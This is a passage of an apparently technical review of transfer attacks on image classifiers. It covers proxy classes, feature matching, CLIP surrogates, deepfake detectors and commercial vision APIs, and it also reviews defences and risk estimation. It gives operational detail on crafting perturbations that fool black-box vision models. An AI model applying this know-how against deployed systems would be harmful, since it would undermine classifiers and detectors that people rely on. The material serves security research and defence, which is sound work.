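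The two pairs that appeared in both tests had similar results. Boats produced "large vehicle" 2.1% and 6.3% of the time, and musical instruments produced "clothing" 8.9% and 8.2% of the time. The lower average in Test 2 is therefore probably due to a shortage of good proxies rather than a general weakness of surrogates with unfamiliar classes.

All 21 pairs came from the strongest matches in the preliminary counts, yet several hardly worked. Inkawhich and colleagues conclude that a strong match is not enough for reliable success, though they expect it is necessary. Their pairs covered only 9 of the 15 target classes in Test 1 and 7 of the 15 in Test 2. An attacker who needs one of the remaining classes should expect results below these averages.

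The attack's success also depended on the original picture. With lizards as the proxy, it made the target label 84% of monkey pictures "snake", but only 32% of clothing pictures.

A final test used surrogates trained on ImageNet and targets trained on Places365, a scene dataset. About ten classes appear in both. The feature attack's success rate averaged 43.7% over eight pairs with the same class on both sides and 26.4% over twelve pairs with only related classes. But some related pairs did better than identical ones, with "mountain tent" producing "campsite" 59.5% of the time and "barn" producing "barn" only 20.9% of the time. A tent identifies a campsite in a photograph, so visual similarity may matter more than how close the two concepts are.

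Queries helped with every pair that has published query results. With monkeys as the proxy for the weasel family, the feature attack alone succeeded on 24% of images. Another 500 queries solved about half of the failures, while RGF starting from the original images solved only 12% of all images with the same number of queries. The failed images were therefore better starting points than the originals, as in the hybrid attack. But the feature attack alone succeeded on more than 22% of images for each of these pairs, so the saving in queries might disappear with a proxy as poor as boats.

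### Copying the features of an example image

An attacker who has a picture of the chosen class does not need a proxy. In *Breaking Dataset Boundaries*, Gonçalves, Miyazaki and Omachi (2025) train a generator that takes the picture to be changed and an example of the chosen class, and produces a perturbation. The generator learns to make the perturbed picture's features point in the same direction as the example's at one inner layer of the surrogate. This training needs no class labels, so the attacker can later supply an example of a class that neither the generator nor the surrogate has seen.

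They object that earlier attacks across datasets relied on a surrogate trained on the target's own dataset. Without such a surrogate, two earlier methods chose the right class less than 2% of the time on classifiers of birds, aircraft and cars. The new method reached 11% to 20% with a DenseNet-121 surrogate trained on ImageNet and a budget of 16/255. Each classifier had 100 to 200 classes, so random guessing would score 1% or less.

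The results were much worse on some simpler tasks. On STL-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the method produced the chosen class about 6% of the time, below the 10% expected from guessing. On CIFAR-10 it scored between 9% and 13%. Matching the features of one picture is much less reliable for producing a chosen class than using a good proxy, though it requires no preliminary queries. The two approaches faced different targets, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

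A similar architecture can still help when the datasets differ. *Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features* (2025) compares attacks on classifiers for other datasets and reports that a VGG-19 surrogate did best against the VGG-like targets for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

### Random directions from unrelated classes

Output diversified sampling (ODS), the method from *Diversity can be Transferred*, does not look for the chosen class at all. It gives each of the surrogate's outputs a random weight between −1 and 1, and calculates how to change the image so that the weighted sum rises fastest:

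v = ∇(w · f(x)) / ‖∇(w · f(x))‖

Here f(x) is the list of the surrogate's outputs, w is the list of random weights, and the gradient is with respect to the image. The attacker uses v in place of a random direction in a query attack, and decides whether to keep the change based on the target's answers.

Suppose a surrogate was trained only on violins, teapots and canoes, and the attacker wants to change a picture of a dog. One ODS draw might give "violin" a positive weight and "teapot" a negative one. The resulting change to the image alters the curves and textures that the surrogate uses to recognise violins, though a person would not see a violin in it. A dog classifier may respond to some of the same curves and textures, whereas random noise usually has little effect on it. When both models were trained on ImageNet, small changes along ODS directions spread the target's outputs about ten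 times as widely as random noise did.

However, Tashiro and colleagues found that ODS lost this advantage when the surrogate was an untrained network. ODS seems to suit targeted attacks better than following the surrogate's loss. With one surrogate and the ℓ2 norm, it took 1,043 queries on average, compared with 2,296 for P-RGF.

The test of ODS with unrelated classes used five ResNet-18 surrogates trained on 100 ImageNet classes that did not appear in the attack experiments. These surrogates guided the label-only Boundary Attack against an ImageNet ResNet-50. The table shows the median ℓ2 distance from the original image, where smaller is better.

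| Source of directions | Untargeted, 1,000 queries | Untargeted, 10,000 queries | Targeted, 1,000 queries | Targeted, 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 45.07 | 4.30 | 73.94 | 27.05 |
| Surrogates with 100 unrelated classes | 11.27 | 0.98 | 41.67 | 8.39 |
| Surrogates with all of ImageNet | 7.57 | 0.57 | 27.24 | 3.76 |

Surrogates with unrelated classes kept most of the benefit. After 10,000 untargeted queries, they reduced the distance by 77% compared with random noise, while the fully trained surrogates reduced it by 87%. The loss is larger when measured in queries, since the fully trained surrogates needed only 5,000 to reach 0.98.

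The targeted attacks started from an image of the chosen class. That image supplied the class information the surrogates lacked, so the surrogates only had to provide useful candidate changes.

The test is weaker than the paper's term "out-of-distribution" suggests. The surrogates were not trained on the classes involved in the attack, but the target was an ordinary ImageNet classifier trained on all 1,000 classes, including the surrogates' 100. It had probably also trained on the surrogates' images. Part of the remaining gap may have nothing to do with classes, because the fully trained set contained four different architectures and the other set contained five copies of one. These differences work in opposite directions, so the results do not isolate the effect of losing the classes.

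### A surrogate trained on 1,000 images

A surrogate may not have to classify images well if the attacker mainly needs simple features such as edges and textures. In *Towards Lightweight Black-Box Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained a small version of ResNet-18 on 1,000 images from ImageNet's validation set for an attack that used no queries. The surrogate classified 96% of those images correctly but only about 2% of new ones, so it had memorised its training set.

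The attack uses the surrogate's early layers rather than its final output. It picks a guide image from another class and changes the original image so that its early features resemble the guide's. Early layers respond to edges, colours and small patterns that occur in almost every photograph. A thousand photographs are far too few to learn what distinguishes 1,000 classes, but they contain millions of small patches, which may be enough to learn these patterns. Every later layer of the target depends on the early ones, so disturbing those features can change the target's final answer.

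The surrogate's early layers still differ somewhat from the target's. Sun and colleagues treat this difference as if it were a disturbance of the image. If the surrogate's first-layer weights are W and the target's are W + WA for some matrix A, then

(W + WA)x = W(x + Ax)

so the target's first layer responds to x as the surrogate's would to a slightly different image. They therefore look for a perturbation that still works when the original and the guide image undergo the worst small disturbance. They call this correction Error TransFormer (ETF).

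The table gives the average accuracy of seven ImageNet targets under attack. All the attacks are versions of PGD, and lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

| Surrogate's training images | Part of the surrogate used | ℓ∞ budget 0.1 | ℓ∞ budget 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 67.0% | 67.0% |
| 1,000 | Final output | 50.3% | 58.8% |
| 1,000 | Early layers | 26.7% | 47.6% |
| 1,000 | Early layers with ETF | 17.4% | 42.6% |
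| 1.2 million | Final output | 14.3% | 23.7% |

With the larger budget of 0.1, which allows changes of about 25 steps out of 255, the small surrogate came within about 3 percentage points of the one trained on the full dataset. Sun and colleagues emphasise this result. At 0.05, or about 13 steps, the gap grew to 19 points, and the small surrogate caused little more than half as much damage as the full-data one. Sun and colleagues do not report the effect of random noise of the same size, so some of the damage at 0.1 may not depend on the surrogate.

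Several other results support the explanation based on early layers. The examples transferred much worse when the attack used the surrogate's last layer instead. Random crops and other alterations of the training images help a network learn general patterns from few pictures, and training the surrogate without them left the targets 35.5% accurate instead of 17.4%. A surrogate trained without labels did almost as well as one trained with them, lowering the targets' accuracy to 18.1%. A surrogate trained on only two images still lowered it to 39.4%.

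The early-layer attack also did better against robust targets. It reduced the accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained to resist changes of 4/255 from 55.6% to 29.1%, while the attack on the fully trained surrogate's output reduced it to 48.1%. The fully trained surrogate was a normal model, so its poor result matches the earlier comparisons.

The 1,000 images in these experiments came from the same source as the target's training set and had the same classes, so Suya and colleagues would call this complete overlap with little data. Success in this setting does not imply that a surrogate trained on images from another source or of other classes would also succeed.

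Sun and colleagues separately tested mismatched data, using a ResNet-50 pretrained on STL-10. It reduced the targets' average accuracy to 16.0%, slightly lower than the 17.4% for the surrogate trained on ImageNet images. But the STL-10 surrogate also had a larger architecture and more training images, which could have hidden any harm from the mismatch. The mismatch was also mild, because STL-10's photographs come from the wider ImageNet database.

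The attacks in this experiment were untargeted. A targeted attack, which has to produce a chosen class, probably requires later features, which combine simple patterns into parts of objects. On the ResNet-50 surrogates, Inkawhich and colleagues got their best results from layers in the second half of the network, and Gonçalves and colleagues also chose a layer well past the early ones. A surrogate that has learned only edges and textures may be enough to stop a target from recognising a dog, but not to make it classify the dog as a lorry.

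### Surrogates that match images with text

CLIP gives an attacker another way to add a missing class to the surrogate, by typing its name (for example, "leopard"). It has an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn pictures and captions into lists of numbers called embeddings. Training on huge collections of captioned pictures from the web makes the embedding of a picture similar to that of its caption. To classify an image, CLIP compares its embedding with those of the class names and picks the closest.

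*One Surrogate to Fool Them All* uses this to build a single perturbation that should make many images look like the chosen class. Suppose the chosen class is "lorry" and one of the attacker's pictures shows a dog. The attack adjusts the perturbation until the change it causes in the picture's embedding points in roughly the same direction as the change from the text embedding of "dog" to that of "lorry". Comparing changes instead of whole embeddings reduces the influence of features peculiar to the attacker's pictures.

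The attack makes no queries. Its best targeted success rates were 99.4% on CIFAR-10 models, 98.2% on CIFAR-100, 92.1% on Caltech-101 and 85.1% on ImageNet. The tests covered 85 models, and the typical rate was lower. The attacker also has to know the names of all the target's classes, and the patient in the earlier hospital example would not know them.

The paper calls the attacker's pictures "out-of-distribution" because they may differ from the target's training data in kind and in labels. But the attacker uses these pictures only to build the perturbation, and most of the surrogate's knowledge comes from CLIP's training data. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) provides evidence that the attacker's pictures matter less. It used CLIP surrogates to build perturbations that work on many images, with pictures from either ImageNet or MSCOCO, a collection of captioned photographs. The average success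 rate over eight classification tasks was 69.2% with ImageNet and 65.4% with MSCOCO.

OpenAI has not released the training data for the original CLIP models, so nobody outside the company can count how many images it shares with a target's training set. The data came from the web, where pictures of dogs, lorries and most other things that ImageNet covers are common, and it may include some of ImageNet's own photographs. A successful attack from CLIP on an ImageNet classifier therefore does not show that a surrogate can succeed with little overlap, because the distribution overlap may be large even though CLIP never learned ImageNet's list of labels.

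The same uncertainty applies when CLIP is the target. Ma and colleagues found that surrogates trained on ImageNet improved their label attack on CLIP, and that adding more surrogates helped further. They take this as evidence that surrogates can help despite very different training. But they attacked only images that CLIP and all five surrogates had classified correctly, which favours images that the models process in similar ways.

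Attacks seem to transfer better within one family of encoders. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026) reports results for DRA, an existing attack, on models that match MSCOCO images with their captions. When the surrogate was a CLIP transformer and the task was to find the right caption, DRA succeeded 80.7% of the time on a convolutional CLIP model and 52.9% of the time on ALBEF, a different image-text model. The two CLIP models differ in architecture but probably had the same training data, which suggests that shared data helped. But they also had the same training method, while ALBEF's was different, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the data from that of the method. DRA changes the text as well as the image, so these rates overstate the effect of changing the image alone.

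Sometimes the surrogate is part of the target. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) uses the CLIP encoder ViT-L/14 as a surrogate to attack models that answer questions about images. Two of its targets, LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, contain the same encoder, so the attacker has full access to the part that processes the image. Its other targets, including Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3, have different encoders and are a better black-box test, although their training data could still overlap with CLIP's.

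*GeoThreat* (2026) uses five CLIP encoders as surrogates to attack models that caption or classify satellite and aerial images. Two of the targets specialise in such images, which makes a difference in training data more likely. But ViT-L/14 is again among the surrogates and LLaVA among the targets, and the web also contains satellite images, so the unusual subject alone doesn't show that the overlap was weak.

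Captioning models can be hard to fool even with a surrogate trained on web data. *DarkLLM* (2026), which uses a language model to turn written instructions into perturbations, reports untargeted success rates of 19.3% for captioning MSCOCO photos and 19.0% for Flickr30k photos, slightly higher than X-Transfer's. A low rate doesn't prove that the overlap was weak, because a captioning model processes the image further after encoding it, which may undo the effect of a perturbation that would fool a simple classifier.

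## Estimating the risk to a model with private training data

Someone defending a private classifier has access to the target model and knows its training data, but doesn't know which surrogate an attacker will use. They can build attacks on any surrogate they can obtain, run them against their own model and count how many succeed. The hard part is deciding which surrogates to try and how to interpret the results.

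### Sixty deepfake detectors

Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, trained 60 classifiers to tell real faces from manipulated ones. They trained one for each combination of six network designs (called backbones), two kinds of pretraining and five training sets. Three backbones were convolutional and three were transformers, and each was pretrained on either ImageNet or a face-recognition dataset. Four of the training sets each contained one kind of fake, such as swapped faces or wholly synthetic ones, and the fifth contained all four kinds. Each detector served as a surrogate for the other 59, which gave 3,540 surrogate-target pairs.

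The attacks changed 2,000 fake images by at most 8/255 to make the surrogate classify them as real. AutoAttack combines a self-adjusting version of PGD with two other attacks, including the Square Attack. CW-EOT averages its loss over ten slightly rotated, shifted, rescaled and noisy copies of the image at each of 100 steps, and keeps changing the image until the surrogate classifies it as real by a set margin. An attack counted as a success if the target classified the image as fake before the attack and as real after it.

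To isolate each factor, Mamede and colleagues compared pairs of detectors that matched in the other respects. To measure the effect of the backbone, for example, they held both detectors' pretraining and training data fixed and compared pairs that shared a backbone with pairs that didn't. The table shows how many percentage points each shared factor added to the success rate.

| Shared by surrogate and target | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
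|---|---|---|
| Backbone | 22.3 | 13.5 |
| Pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| Training data | 3.2 | 19.0 |
| Architecture family only (convolutional or transformer) | 3.7 | 7.1 |

All eight differences are statistically significant, so private training data gives some protection, but how much depends on the attack, which the defender doesn't choose. The figures in the third row probably understate the value of fully private data, because all the detectors were trained on the same real photographs and only the fake images differed.

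Shared images don't guarantee transfer. The combined training set contained every edited face in the face-editing set, yet CW-EOT succeeded only 13% to 14% of the time between detectors trained on these two sets. It succeeded 24% to 34% of the time between detectors trained on the combined set and those trained on the other three sets.

Pretraining matters to anyone who fine-tunes a public model on private images. Under CW-EOT, surrogates pretrained on ImageNet fooled targets with the same pretraining 27% of the time on average. When the surrogate and target had different pretraining, the rates were 6% and 12%. This agrees with the earlier study of medical images.

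### The average surrogate and the best of many

Mamede and colleagues found that, averaged over all surrogates, AutoAttack succeeded 7.21% of the time and CW-EOT 19.52%. But for 96.37% of images, at least one combination of surrogate and attack produced a version that fooled the target.

The two figures can differ widely. For example, suppose a defender tests ten images with three surrogates. Attacks from surrogate A fool the target on images 1 and 2, those from B on images 3 and 4, and those from C on image 5. The average success rate is 17% and the best single surrogate reaches 20%, but 50% of the images have at least one attack that works.

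With 59 surrogates and two attacks, each image had 118 candidates. Over that many attempts, even weak attacks are likely to succeed at least once. If AutoAttack's 59 candidates each had an independent 7.21% chance of success, at least one would work 98.8% of the time. The actual figure for AutoAttack alone was 91.9%, presumably because attacks from most of the surrogates fail on some images.

The 96.37% is an upper bound on what an attacker could achieve with these 118 candidates. To reach it, the attacker must know which candidate works for each image, and can only learn this by querying the target. The target only has to return a label, but the attacker may have to submit many versions of the same image. The target's total risk could be higher, since a better surrogate or a query attack could succeed where all the candidates fail.

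A stricter version removes every surrogate that has the target's backbone or was trained on all the target's fakes. This leaves 30 or 40 surrogates per target and lowers the figure to 64.48%. CW-EOT alone reaches 62.59%, compared with 29.71% for AutoAttack. The remaining surrogates can still share the target's pretraining, its real photographs and, for targets trained on all four kinds of fake, some of its fakes. The figure therefore represents an attacker who lacks part of the target's training recipe, not one whose data are entirely different.

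Part of the vulnerability may also come from weak detectors. On the full mixture of fakes, the detectors ranked a random fake above a random real image only 75.3% of the time on average, where guessing gives 50%. Most were trained on one kind of fake but attacked on all four, so many images may have been close to the decision threshold before the attack. Mamede and colleagues don't report how often random noise of the same size would have changed a detector's answer. They also trained each detector only once, so some differences between individual pairs may be due to chance.

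### Choosing surrogates for a test

A defender can't test every possible surrogate. In *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, Cox and Bunzel (2025) propose choosing some that resemble the target and some that don't. The similar ones should expose the weaknesses most likely to transfer, and the dissimilar ones should cover weaknesses that the similar ones miss.

They measure resemblance with centered kernel alignment (CKA). The tester runs the same n images through both networks and records, for each network, how similar its internal activations are for every pair of images. This gives two n-by-n tables, K and L. After centring them, so that a general tendency towards high or low similarity doesn't count, the score is

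CKA = ⟨K, L⟩ / (‖K‖ · ‖L‖)

which is the cosine between the two tables. It is high if the images that look alike to one network also look alike to the other.

Most convolutional networks have similarity scores between 0.32 and 0.57 with one another. Cox and Bunzel therefore suggest counting a surrogate as similar if it scores above about 0.55 and dissimilar if it scores below about 0.35. They recommend at least three surrogates, preferably five or more, with at least one from each group. A regression would then estimate the risk from the results.

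CKA probably doesn't predict transfer well enough to estimate this risk. Cox and Bunzel cite earlier work in which it helped to estimate success rates, but they report no experiment of their own. CKA compares how networks represent ordinary images, while transfer depends on how their losses respond to small changes in those images. It also gives each pair of models the same score for every attack. Among the deepfake detectors, a shared backbone mattered most under AutoAttack and shared pretraining mattered most under CW-EOT, so no single score could rank the surrogates correctly for both.

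A defender also has little need for a proxy such as CKA, since they can compute the gradient alignment directly or run the attack. CKA could still help narrow down a long list of surrogates. The tester should then also compare the surrogates with one another, because two that are both unlike the target may be nearly identical to each other, and the second would add little to the test.

*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a benchmark of transfer attacks, calls for testing on a varied set of models that includes convolutional networks, transformers and defended models. In that benchmark, a basic attack built on four convolutional networks fooled those four at least 99.4% of the time but a vision transformer only 32.2% of the time. The reported average success rate of 66.8% includes the four surrogates, and without them it falls to 52.2%.

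The set of surrogates should include both normal and robust models, since Fenaux and colleagues found that each kind works better on average against targets of its own kind. According to *The Scissors Effect*, using robust surrogates with random resizing may make the target look safer than it is. Masked PGD can add a rough lower bound for surrogates that have few of the target's classes.

### Why success on the surrogate is a poor guide

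An attack that almost always works on its surrogate may rarely work on the target. AutoAttack succeeded on 99.78% of images when the deepfake detector under attack was also the surrogate, but on an average of only 7.21% against other detectors.

In 2023, Suya and colleagues tracked success rates on both the surrogates and the target during the attack. Success on the surrogates reached 100% almost immediately, while success on the target was still low and kept rising for many more steps. An attacker who stopped at that point would have missed most of the eventual success on the target, so a defender who ends the test there will underestimate the risk.

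The surrogate's loss isn't a reliable sign of success on the target either. In targeted attacks on a normal DenseNet, the loss kept improving after success on the target had levelled off. In untargeted attacks on a robust Inception network, success on the target peaked after about ten steps, but the surrogate's loss kept rising until the end. A defender can instead save the images at several stages and test each batch on the target.

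The likely reason is that an image just past the surrogate's decision boundary may still be on the correct side of the target's. Attacks that look for the smallest change that fools the surrogate are especially likely to produce such images. This may also help explain why CW-EOT, which requires a margin, transferred better than AutoAttack.

### Commercial vision services in 2022

In laboratory tests, researchers know the target's classes and training data. Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, checked whether laboratory findings held for four commercial vision services from Alibaba, Amazon, Baidu and Google. They used 180 combinations of surrogate and attack to test object recognition and gender classification of faces. They informed the companies, and their results describe the services at the time of testing.

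The services returned several labels per image, and these didn't match the surrogates' classes. For example, a service might label a baseball "sports". The researchers therefore listed the labels that counted as correct for each class by hand. Averaged over all settings with ResNet surrogates, between 6% and 23% of the attacked object images received no correct label, depending on the service.

The table compares the results with earlier laboratory findings.

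| Laboratory finding | Result on the services |
|---|---|
| Targeted attacks almost never transfer | The service returned the surrogate's wrong class for 3% to 10% of images |
| Simpler surrogates transfer better | Depth had no consistent effect |
| VGG surrogates transfer best | No architecture was best overall |
| One-step attacks transfer better than PGD | Confirmed |
| A larger gap between the surrogate's raw outputs helps | Often made no difference |

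The finding about simple surrogates comes from Demontis and colleagues, who measured complexity by the variability of the loss, whereas Mao and colleagues measured it by the number of layers. ResNets with 18, 34 and 50 layers did equally well on objects, but the 18-layer one did slightly better on faces. Among VGG networks, the 16-layer version beat both shallower and deeper ones by about 8 points. Depth is therefore a poor way to choose a surrogate, but this doesn't contradict the earlier finding, because the two studies measured complexity differently.

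Pretraining also had mixed effects. On objects, it lowered untargeted success by about 2 points and raised targeted success by about the same amount. On faces, it raised success by 1 to 2 points. Mao and colleagues suggest that simpler tasks benefit more from pretraining, but they retrained only the last layer for objects and the whole network for faces, which could explain the difference.

Adding rotated, flipped and recoloured copies of the images to the surrogate's training data barely changed the attack's success, and adversarial training lowered it by only about 2 points on faces. Neither change tests the effect of overlap in training data, because the underlying photographs stayed the same and the services' training data were secret.

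On objects, the choice of service explained about 65% of the variation in untargeted success and the choice of attack another 24%. Pretraining and changes to the surrogate's data together explained about 1%. A control experiment suggests a problem with the measurements, so this small share may not mean that the surrogate hardly matters. The researchers generated random patterns that moved every colour value by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and kept the first pattern that fooled the surrogate. These patterns fooled the services 16.5% to 39.1% of the time, which was above the average of the other attacks on every service.

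Much of the measured success may therefore have come from degrading the images, not from a weakness shared with the surrogate. The success rates also include any images a service would have mislabelled without an attack. The study shows that transfer attacks could affect deployed systems, but a defender can't use it to work out how much protection private training data gave.

### Training against public models

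A defender can also train the target to resist the surrogates an attacker is most likely to have. *PubDef* (Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues, 2023) assumes that the attacker uses a public model for the same task and can't train or fine-tune a model or run a query attack. It also assumes that the defender knows the same public models and keeps the target's parameters secret.

Ordinary adversarial training attacks the model being trained, so it must produce new examples as the model changes. PubDef builds its examples with PGD on a few public models before training begins, then trains the target to classify both the original and the altered images correctly. This roughly halves the training time. The target also has an easier task, because it only has to resist perturbations that work on other models.

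Sitawarin and colleagues tested each target against 264 attacks, made by pairing each of 24 public models with each of 11 attack algorithms. Each cell in the table gives accuracy on unaltered images, then accuracy under the most damaging attack.

| Dataset | No defence | Best adversarially trained model | PubDef |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.3%, 0.0% | 85.3%, 68.8% | 96.1%, 88.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 81.5%, 0.0% | 68.8%, 32.8% | 76.2%, 50.8% |
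| ImageNet | 80.4%, 0.0% | 63.0%, 36.2% | 78.6%, 63.0% |

(Elsewhere the paper gives the last figure as 62.3%.)

PubDef did this after training on only three or four of the 264 attacks. Against the rest, accuracy fell by at most 1.7 points on CIFAR-10, 1.8 on CIFAR-100 and 7.6 on ImageNet. Attacks on four surrogates at once did no better than the best single surrogate.

But this resistance to unseen surrogates depends on training against similar ones. The CIFAR-10 target was trained against one public model of each of four kinds: normal, robust to ℓ∞ changes, robust to ℓ2 changes, and robust to corruptions such as blur. Accuracy under attack fell by 28.5 points when the ℓ2 model was left out and by 31.7 when the corruption model was left out. The unseen models were all of these four kinds, so the test doesn't show how the target would fare against a fifth. Sitawarin and colleagues acknowledge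 that an attacker who trains a private surrogate might get past the defence.

The accuracy figures are also for an attacker who uses the same surrogate and algorithm on every image. If the attacker could choose the best of the 264 for each image, as in the deepfake study, accuracy would be the same or lower.

A defender whose data are unlike any public collection may also have few public models for the task to train against. Serrano and colleagues found in 2026 that training deepfake detectors on examples from several surrogates and attacks made them more resistant, but that the benefit shrank when the datasets differed.

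Newer defences try to lower gradient alignment directly. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers a developer who deploys a private model and releases a public one, fine-tuned so that its gradients differ from the private model's while its accuracy stays high. In that study, accuracy hardly changed, but an attacker could recover much of the lost transfer by training additional models, because the method changes only one surrogate and doesn't fix the target's weaknesses.

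*DRIFT* (2025) leaves the classifier unchanged and puts a set of trained filters in front of it. Training keeps the predictions stable but makes the gradients through different filters point in different directions, so an attack that suits one filter should work less well through another. Reducing alignment between the filters is not quite the same as reducing alignment with an outside surrogate, which doesn't use them. A convincing test of the defense would use surrogates that the defender neither trained nor chose.

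### Limiting queries and feedback

PubDef relies on other measures to stop query attacks. On CIFAR-10, 1,000 queries of the Square Attack reduced PubDef's accuracy to 8.8%, compared with 67.3% for the adversarially trained model. Adding random noise to each input raised PubDef's accuracy under this attack to 79.8%, slightly above that of the adversarially trained model with the same noise. The noise also lowered PubDef's accuracy on unaltered images from 96.1% to 88.9%. An attack designed to average out the noise might do better, though it would need more queries.

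Returning only a label makes gradients much harder to estimate, but it is less effective against an attacker who has prepared many candidate images, because the attacker can still tell from the label whether each one worked. Limiting repeated attempts or monitoring for nearly identical images addresses that risk more directly. The test result a defender relies on should depend on how well these measures work. The success rate of a single well-chosen surrogate is the relevant figure if one failed attempt exposes the attacker, but if the attacker can try dozens of versions of the same image unnoticed, the defender should plan for the chance that at least one succeeds.
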